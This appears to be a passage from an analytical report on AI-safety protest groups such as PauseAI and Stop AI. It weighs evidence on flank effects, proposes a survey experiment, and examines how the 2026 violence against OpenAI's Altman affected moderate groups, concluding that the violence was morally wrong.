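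Some reported results are also disputed. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that people who joined the February march in London because of present-day harms later came to support a pause "of their own accord" at a citizens' assembly. An attendee who is considering donating to PauseAI remembers tables of about eight people listing their worries, and nobody changing their mind. The organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march.

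### Do small protests grow?

A PauseAI organiser argued in an online debate that small protests are the only way to get big ones. One sceptic had joined protests against an American internet piracy bill and a new railway station in his German home town, and remembered both being large almost from the start. He thought that media attention comes before big protests, and that a movement that hasn't grown for many months probably won't. PauseAI's protests in San Francisco had stayed at about 25 to 40 people.

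Another participant replied that southern Germany had a long history of environmental protest, which the railway campaign could build on. He added that Germany had mass protests after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster because it already had a strong environmental movement, while other countries had very little protest. On this view, a small group is worth maintaining even if it never grows by itself, because it will be ready when such an event happens.

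Turnout in late 2026 fits this second view better. Protests in London grew from around 300 people in February to a reported 1,000 in November, after the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation had made AI risk front-page news. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *The pro-Anthropic protest* that the San Francisco rally drew over 100 people although its organisers had planned it only a couple of days ahead. Gathering that many people so quickly would have been hard if none of them had already known each other. But growth was uneven, and only about two dozen people came to the "Freeze AI Now" rally at OpenAI's office in October.

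These numbers remain small for a movement that says everyone's life is at stake. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* says that only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a planned march on Washington named after Yudkowsky and Soares's book, fewer than work in or around AI safety. It adds that almost no major safety organisation apart from PauseAI had tried activism or coalition-building until recently.

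### Could early protests harden opinion?

One critic also worried that protests could make a bad first impression. Passers-by who have never heard of extinction risk may see people shouting and think of cranks or vandals. A placard can't explain much of the argument to correct that impression, and an AI company could later reinforce it by comparing protesters to extremists. The critic didn't claim that protests do more harm than good, but wanted PauseAI to find out whether they do before holding more.

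The organiser answered that there was no evidence of a backlash. A volunteer who hands out leaflets reported that strangers were most sceptical when they thought he was in favour of AI, and that between a quarter and a half were open to talk of extinction. His account is weak evidence because people who stop for a leaflet differ from those who walk past.

By 2026 the worry about first impressions had also become less pressing. Most Americans already expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, so a protester was unlikely to give them their first opinion of it. Research on other movements also suggests that a legal march is fairly safe. In Joly and colleagues' German study, people were much more favourable to a climate protest in a park than to one that blocked the road. The risk of hardening opinion therefore applies more to blockades, and to unfamiliar demands such as a ban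 on recursive self-improvement, which most people would need explained.

### Keeping a distance

PauseAI distinguishes itself from Stop AI most clearly by its rule against illegal action. Its leaders back the rule by licensing the PauseAI brand to national chapters, and the central organisation can withdraw the licence. Every member also signs a code of conduct, and important press requests go to the communications director. PauseAI says it won't ally with groups whose tactics it expects to undermine its aims.

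The separation has not always been so clear, and a journalist could easily find connections. Transformer quotes Trazzi, who had found a small, brief PauseAI protest frustrating and decided that companies respond to people who come every day and are "actually being annoying". According to Transformer's guide to the groups, PauseAI also co-organised a protest in 2024 with a man who became a senior figure in Stop AI.

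Stop AI's attacks on moderates have made it easy to tell the two apart. In February 2025, one of its protesters climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called a speaker a murderer. The speaker chaired the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Two months later, a protester shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio, one of the most eminent AI researchers to warn of extinction. Few people who saw either incident would have thought Stop AI and the moderates were working together.

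Bengio also keeps his distance from PauseAI, according to Fournes. A supporter had noticed that FLI's statement on superintelligence attracted far more signatures than a similar one from PauseAI, and asked Fournes whether people agreed with PauseAI but didn't want to be associated with it. Fournes mostly blamed a lack of money and contacts. He added that people like Bengio deliberately stay away from PauseAI's advocacy to protect a middle-ground position, which hides some of PauseAI's support. Fournes is describing other people's motives, and his explanation is convenient for him. If he is right, some of PauseAI's allies consider it too radical, just as PauseAI considers Stop AI too radical to work with.

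Other organisations keep their distance by choosing their staff and methods carefully. ControlAI holds no demonstrations. The Center for AI Safety hired the podcaster John Sherman as its director of public engagement in 2025, but quickly parted with him after an old remark about burning down AI labs surfaced.

A shared name makes it much harder for groups to distance themselves from each other, and guilt by association can affect them even when, like PauseAI and PauseAI US, both obey the law and want a pause. The two are legally separate and have different leaders, but critics say the public will credit or blame both for what either does, whatever disclaimers they publish. One policy advocate who objects to Elmore's personal attacks on people in AI safety says he won't give money to PauseAI US while she is associated with it, or to PauseAI while it shares the name and fails to describe how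 closely the two were linked at the start.

### What the research on other movements suggests

Stop AI pairs radical tactics with a radical demand, the combination that helped moderates least in Simpson and colleagues' experiments. Its blockades are also milder than the stone-throwing and property damage in those experiments, so PauseAI may not look much gentler by comparison. Outsiders may well group the two together, because PauseAI's demand to pause advanced AI sounds similar to Stop AI's demand to ban superintelligence.

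More basically, few people may know Stop AI exists. Most Britons surveyed before the M25 blockade had already heard of Just Stop Oil. No comparable figure seems to exist for Stop AI, but most Americans probably haven't heard of it, since it is known mainly for blocking a few doors in San Francisco. Any flank effect is therefore probably limited to people who follow AI closely, including journalists, AI company employees and some congressional staff.

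Simpson and colleagues' results weakly suggest that moderates may benefit more from a protester with a mild demand. Trazzi fits that description, since he used an extreme tactic, a hunger strike, to ask for a conditional promise. However, the experiments tested blockades, vandalism and violence, so they provide little evidence about how people react to a hunger strike, which endangers only the person fasting and doesn't stop anyone from getting to work.

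Some people who share the strikers' fears opposed the fasts in 2025. They argued that the strikers were risking their lives for too small a chance of influencing a company, and that a community worried about saving lives should discourage this. They also thought a hunger strike was a poor choice for anyone who didn't want to portray an executive who refused the strikers' demands as a villain. A supporter replied that every protest implies its target is doing something wrong. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. Someone can believe without hypocrisy that extinction is close and that a fast or a blockade won't prevent it.

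The arrests of 19 November illustrate how a small blockade can overshadow a legal rally. Coxon attended, and David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, spoke. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that by 2:30 p.m. most of the crowd had left and police were handcuffing at least four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors. That headline and KQED's, *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026), both led with the arrests. The articles did explain what the protesters feared, and editors might have given a rally without arrests less space. But someone who read only the headlines would have learned about the arrests and nothing about the other hundred people at the rally.

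### Companies are a different target

A company doesn't need votes, so protesters have to threaten something else it values. Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, quotes Callender's reasoning that a fast of 40 days or more would be bad press for Anthropic. Protest did not seem to worry investors. Anthropic's share sale was the largest ever, and trading began on the day of the rally.

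Competition also discourages any one company from giving in. If Anthropic alone stopped training models, its rivals would presumably continue, and executives can cite this as a reason to refuse. Trazzi accounted for this by demanding that DeepMind halt only if the others agreed. A government can address the problem by binding every company in its territory, which is one reason PauseAI directs most of its work at legislators.

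Employees may be easier to influence than investors. Tadepalli quotes a New York Times article by Jasmine Sun, who reported that some Anthropic staff had asked whether the company should stop training better models even without a guarantee from competitors. Amodei rejected the idea and urged them to stop listening to outside activists. Some staff were probably listening, then, though the activists may have been writers and researchers rather than protesters.

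Tadepalli thinks the November rally was too gentle towards these employees. Some signs made jokes that only insiders would understand, and one reminded Anthropic of its past promises. A speaker shouted "shut it down!" and then took back the microphone to explain that he meant recursive self-improvement. Tadepalli says this would look like a family quarrel to a reporter. He helped organise a graduate student strike at the University of California in 2022. Many strikers liked their own supervisors, and he says the professors he spoke to understood that the strike wasn't personal. AI company staff might be less forgiving, because the strikers wanted the university to keep running, while the protesters want to end the staff's work.

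No AI company is known to have done what Staples did when it turned to a moderate group, the Environmental Defense Fund, to escape a radical one. If one did, it would probably choose a policy institute that wants audits and disclosure over PauseAI, whose demand would stop the company's main business. The White House accord committed six companies to outside auditors, but nothing suggests that hunger strikes or blockades led to it.

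The closest thing to a company concession came after an open letter rather than a blockade. PauseAI's British branch got 60 policymakers to sign the letter to Hassabis, and TIME's article on it revealed that Google DeepMind had not given the British government's AI institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, the company gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

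### Is there any direct evidence?

There is very little evidence on whether AI protests help moderate safety groups. None of the major polls on AI risk appears to have asked what people think of PauseAI or Stop AI. Campaigners can list the outlets that covered them, and da Rui and Fournes note that newspapers illustrated stories about public concern with photographs of placards from the February march. Berglund and colleagues counted coverage of Just Stop Oil over time, but nobody has done the same for AI protests.

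There is no sign in PauseAI's donations that it has benefited from Stop AI's more radical protests, as moderate civil rights groups benefited from radical ones in Haines's data. Stop AI had been active for about two years when PauseAI warned that its money would run out in October 2026. A large gift then gave PauseAI about two more months of funding. However, PauseAI might have had even less money without Stop AI, and its slow fundraising could equally reflect donors' doubts about protest in general.

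The growth in volunteers and turnout is also hard to interpret because AI was in the news so much. PauseAI had no figures on campaign participation until it introduced an emailing tool in 2026, so there is no good baseline from before Stop AI existed.

Politicians who have engaged with PauseAI seem to have responded to meetings and messages. After PauseAI's Brussels conference, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the European Union's AI Act through Parliament, suggested extending the Act's code of practice to restrict some development. In Australia, a maths teacher with no political connections found that emailing and meeting politicians gradually changed some minds. Another Australian volunteer recalls a politician's staff saying that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. If that is common, a few letters may achieve more than a blockade. No legislator appears to have said that a blockade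 or hunger strike made them more willing to meet a moderate group.

### A survey that would measure the effect

An experiment could use the real groups. Researchers would first ask people whether they had heard of PauseAI or Stop AI, then randomly give each person one of four news reports:

- PauseAI holds a legal march, and the report mentions no other group.
- PauseAI marches, and Stop AI holds a legal march of its own.
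- PauseAI marches, and Stop AI blocks OpenAI's doors.
- PauseAI marches, Stop AI blocks the doors, and PauseAI publicly condemns the blockade.

Comparing the blockade with Stop AI's legal march would isolate the effect of tactics. Comparing the blockade with the report on PauseAI alone would show whether the presence of a radical group helps at all, which Simpson and colleagues' design couldn't test. The last report would show whether disowning the radicals matters, as it did in Austria. Participants could rate PauseAI, a policy institute and a pause, divide a small real donation between organisations, and answer the same questions a month later.

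The sample would need about 3,200 people, 800 for each of the four versions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, the size Simpson and colleagues found. The number per version is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.14² = 800.

The effect on legislators would need a separate test. PauseAI could run one using the database it is setting up of its contacts with politicians and their replies. In a random half of its emails, it could add a sentence saying that it obeys the law and has no connection with Stop AI. If those emails got more replies than the others, but only in the weeks after a blockade, that would be good evidence that legislators' offices had been lumping the two groups together.

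## What has violence against AI targets done to AI safety groups?

In November 2025, a co-founder of Stop AI allegedly threatened OpenAI's staff. In April 2026, a man who had posted on the forums of two safety groups allegedly tried to kill Sam Altman. The April attack gave opponents of the AI safety movement a new accusation to make and took up the time of the movement's leaders. Public support for regulating AI doesn't seem to have fallen afterwards, but so much else happened in 2026 that a small drop would be hard to detect.

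### A threat and two attacks

The first incident began when members of Stop AI argued over the wording of a message for a demonstration. Stop AI said that Sam Kirchner later assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money, and renounced nonviolence. The group expelled him and told the police it was worried about the safety of AI developers. On 21 November, members found his home unlocked and empty, and the group alerted the large AI companies.

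WIRED reported that OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside that day. People who called the police said Kirchner had threatened to go to the company's offices and "murder people", according to Goldman. But Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, and a senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff there was no sign of an active one. Kirchner was still missing five months later, so the reported threats remain allegations.

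Early on 10 April 2026, a man threw a firebomb at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home, setting a gate alight but injuring nobody, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), prosecutors allege that he had come to San Francisco to kill Altman, and that he carried a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and mentioned "our impending extinction".

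Two days later, two people in their twenties allegedly fired at Altman's house from a car. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether they had targeted Altman, and Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* notes that OpenAI called the shooting unrelated. Authorities tied only the firebombing to hatred of AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez still describes the attacks on Altman as an escalating pattern, which overstates the evidence if the gunfire had nothing to do with AI.

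The firebombing suspect faces federal explosives and firearms charges, and state charges that include the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. Newsday (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty in state court in May to attempted murder and attempted arson. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best," according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

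According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), Ward said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment. He had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but the defence was not seeking it at that point. No court had found him guilty of anything, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to test whether the evidence justified a trial.

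Police were also unsure whether he had acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) describes their search for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. The article reports no connection between her and any AI group.

### How the groups responded

PauseAI published the most detailed account of its contact with the suspect. It said that none of his 34 messages on its Discord chat server explicitly called for violence, but that moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. He attended no events, took part in no campaigns and had no role in the group. Goldman quotes a message from December 2025 in which he wrote that "it's time to actually act", a phrase that could refer to many kinds of action.

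After the attack, PauseAI banned him. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban, but stopped when PauseAI realised that investigators might need them. A journalist who found the deletions later could have taken them for a cover-up, so PauseAI was wise to disclose them. Most of this account comes from PauseAI, but federal prosecutors did not mention any safety group in their announcement.

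Stop AI had more to explain, because the attack came less than five months after Kirchner's expulsion. It said its current leaders were committed to nonviolence and that it had removed both Kirchner and his co-founder Reichstadter in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which Goldman identifies as PauseAI's largest single funder, condemned the attack the same day. In *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), Anthony Aguirre called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" and urged the authorities to prosecute whoever was responsible.

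None of these statements announced a new rule, and PauseAI and PauseAI US already had strict ones. The clearest change in language came earlier, when Stop AI's new leader, Matthew Hall, said after Kirchner's expulsion that the group would offer a more hopeful message instead of only trying to scare people. The change was incomplete, since Stop AI's statement about Kirchner ended "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win". One forum commenter found that line inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared an attack by the group's co-founder.

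PauseAI and Stop AI both argued that peaceful groups make violence less likely. PauseAI said frightened people look for ways to act, and that without organised movements they would be alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

This is plausible, but the two known cases give it little support. Kirchner had helped start a protest group and allegedly lost patience with nonviolence anyway. The firebombing suspect had found two groups but taken part in neither. But someone who joins a march and calms down never appears in a police report, so nobody can count the attacks that such groups prevent. Stop AI's members did at least report one of their own founders to the police, which isolated individuals could not have done.

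Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks, thinks the movement should do more to prevent radicalisation. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*) that it would be wrong to blame AI safety advocates, but that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action. He wants prevention to be "an active, ongoing effort".

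### Who is to blame?

Two days after the firebombing, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" should look seriously at "what they have helped incite". San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, criticised incendiary rhetoric about AI without singling out the safety movement.

Altman was more conciliatory. He wrote that fear about AI was justified, and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". But the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Links Molotov Attack On Home* quotes his remark that "words have power too", after which he complained about an incendiary article about him. The New Yorker had published a long investigation of him that week.

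Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI safety campaigns, told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence, and that Kirchner's case had been a warning. She acknowledged that Elmore never advocates violence.

Platformer replied that Altman and his fellow executives had been talking this way for a decade. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in 2023 he signed the statement on extinction risk. If such warnings incite people, his own may have done so too. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports that other experts blame a different corporate message. They say that calling AI inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. An executive who says that AI might end humanity and that nobody can stop it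 combines the two messages.

There is little evidence to help choose between these explanations. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), from a research network on online extremism, cites a study that found a "robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. The study is consistent with Weiss-Blatt's concern, but an association doesn't show that fear causes the support. The study also concerns fear of technology, which is much broader than fear of extinction, and very few people who tell a pollster that violence can be justified ever commit it.

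Belief in the danger is a poor predictor of violence. About half of American adults, well over 100 million people, told YouGov in 2025 that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and authorities have accused one man of attacking someone over it. Weiss-Blatt could answer that somebody could die if a warning pushes even one listener to violence. That is true, but it applies equally to warnings about climate change or pandemics, and a society can't stop discussing every danger that might upset an unstable person. This risk is a better argument for careful wording, and for moderators who notice ambiguous messages, than for silence.

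Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that people easily confuse those who want to destroy technology with those who want to regulate or pause it. He recommended engaging with AI's critics because, he said, the Luddites, nineteenth-century English textile workers who broke machines, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns.

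Krishnan was attempting assimilation, since "doomers" covers everyone from policy researchers to the suspect. Most people who agreed with him were probably already hostile to the safety movement. His work in the White House still matters because moderates need access to people like him.

### Police interest in lawful critics

Governments can restrict peaceful groups after violence even if the public never blames those groups, as the FBI's treatment of environmentalists showed. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a possible early case. The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, part of Philadelphia's police department, is a fusion centre, which shares information among local, state and federal police. Its analysts searched social media for posts against data centres and concluded that "domestic violent extremists"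 were probably interested in attacking data centres.

The analysts admitted that they had no specific information about any plan to attack a data centre near Philadelphia. One anonymous post expressed a wish to burn data centres down, but their other examples included a Facebook meme and references to the revolt against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. Their indicators of risk included "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning the kinds of speech and assembly that the constitution protects. They then sent the warning to fusion centres across the country.

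The firebombing can't have caused this, because the centre issued its alert in December 2025, four months earlier. The alert came a few weeks after the lockdown at OpenAI, but it concerned data centres, and nothing connects it to Kirchner. Police evidently didn't need an attack to treat opposition to AI as a possible sign of terrorism. Pennsylvania has also treated activists this way before. In 2010 its governor apologised after the state hired a private firm that wrote alarmist reports on groups including opponents of fracking.

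April's violence could still make such monitoring easier to defend, because a police analyst could now cite real incidents instead of *Dune*. That month, someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor and left a note reading "No data centers", which gave police a more concrete reason to worry about local disputes. Researchers at Princeton had counted a small number of cases, at least six in a year, of threats or harassment against local officials over AI or data centres.

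Federal prosecutors have been more careful than some of the coverage suggests. U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian said he would treat the firebombing as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the suspect meant to change public policy or coerce officials. The Associated Press quoted the promise without the condition. The charges are against one man and concern explosives and an unregistered firearm.

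Companies may also monitor activists. Cybernews reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had a system for doing so. After an attack on a rival's chief executive, any AI company has a good reason to look for threats, and Stop AI itself had alerted company security teams about Kirchner. Monitoring would harm moderates if companies kept files on people who only march or write letters, or passed those files to the police.

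If monitoring frightened people away from legal protest, safety groups might never know, because crowd counts don't include people who stayed at home. Hundreds of people still came to AI protests that autumn, so monitoring hasn't stopped the protests altogether.

### Before and after April 2026

If the firebombing tarnished moderate groups, their donations, their access to politicians and support for regulation should all have fallen after April. All three should have held steady or risen if the attack made these groups look mild by comparison, but they should also have held steady if it made no difference. Steady or rising figures would therefore be evidence against serious damage, but only weak evidence of a contrast effect.

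| Measure | Before the attack | After the attack | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives | 55% in March | 53% in September | Chance |
| Turnout in London | About 300 at a coalition march in February | A reported 1,000 at PauseAI's rally in November | The Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation |
| Local votes on data centres | A town near St Louis voted out its incumbent councillors days earlier | Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 measures in November | Electricity bills and other local concerns |

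Chance alone can easily produce a four-point gap between two polls of about 1,000 people each, so the two-point fall is not evidence that opinion changed. The question also measures pessimism about AI rather than support for rules or for any group. Surveys on regulation found large majorities in favour before and after the attack. Because the pollsters asked different questions, a drop of a few points could have gone unnoticed, though a collapse in support would have been visible.

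There is less evidence about donations. PauseAI ran short of funds in 2026, as would be expected if the violence had tarnished safety groups, but it had never had much money. It then received a large gift, which suggests otherwise, but one donor's decision doesn't show how donors in general responded. A real comparison would need at least monthly donation figures for the main safety groups, which nobody appears to have published.

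Politicians remained interested in AI risk after the firebombing. In an interview Fox Business broadcast five days later, President Trump was asked whether AI needed a kill switch and said "there should be". By September members of both parties were talking about the dangers of AI, and the White House accord followed. This interest does not show that PauseAI kept its access to politicians, since a legislator could have supported a kill switch while refusing to meet protesters.

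Fear of further violence does not explain any of this interest well. In the same week as the attack, Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which could find unknown flaws in decades-old software. According to Platformer, Vice President Vance and the treasury secretary had reportedly questioned AI executives about the security of their models before Mythos came out, so the administration was already worried before the attack on Altman. The Hugging Face break-in followed in July, Coxon resigned in September, and many election candidates campaigned against AI companies.

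A better test would compare groups, because all of them faced the same news. Reporters linked the suspect to PauseAI but not to ControlAI, which also wants drastic limits on AI. If that link hurt PauseAI, it should have lost meetings and donors relative to ControlAI in the weeks after 10 April. The groups could check this in their own calendars and financial records.

The reported losses were smaller and more personal. Questions about the attack interfered with Elmore's work in Washington, and Sizemore said that some of Stop AI's members were anxious about being associated with it. National polls don't capture these losses, but the groups are small and have few people to spare.

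### Could violence give moderates leverage?

In theory, violence might frighten a company or government into bargaining with moderates. Among the reactions, the closest to this idea came from Schiff, an interviewee in The Verge, who hoped the events could be "a constructive wake up call" for companies and policymakers. He also said this did not excuse the people responsible, and he was asking for more thoughtful decisions rather than concessions.

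The theory doesn't apply well to a lone attacker. As in the bargaining example, a concession is worth making only if it ends the disruption, and no safety group could promise Altman that a concession would prevent more attacks. A company that feared another attack would be better off hiring guards than negotiating over the size of its models.

OpenAI does not appear to have conceded anything because of the attack. Altman's post endorsed democratic control of AI and called for new policies to help people through a difficult economic transition. But OpenAI had been backing an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for some serious harms, and Platformer points out that the company had repeatedly fought attempts to regulate it. If OpenAI had dropped its support for the bill that week and opened talks with a moderate group, that would have been the first real example of the bargaining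 theory in AI.

### The moral objection

Even if the firebombing had helped moderate groups, it would have been wrong. Prosecutors say it endangered a security guard as well as Altman, who has a husband and a small child. PauseAI's statement makes this moral argument more than a tactical one. The group says it exists because everyone deserves to be safe, including Altman and the people he loves.

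Killing OpenAI's chief executive would be wrong even if it reduced the danger from AI, because people don't lose their right not to be attacked when a stranger calculates that their deaths would do some good. The stranger's estimate of the danger may also be badly wrong. Someone who believes AI will probably kill everyone might answer that one death is justified if it prevents billions, but this one wouldn't, because OpenAI would appoint another chief executive and its rivals would carry on. A movement that wants democratic control over AI also can't let private individuals decide who may live.

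The same objection limits how moderates may use an attack they had nothing to do with. PauseAI warned that without peaceful movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". It meant this as a reason to support lawful protest, and the claim may be true. But the same words could sound like a threat if an advocate said them to an official while asking for a pause.
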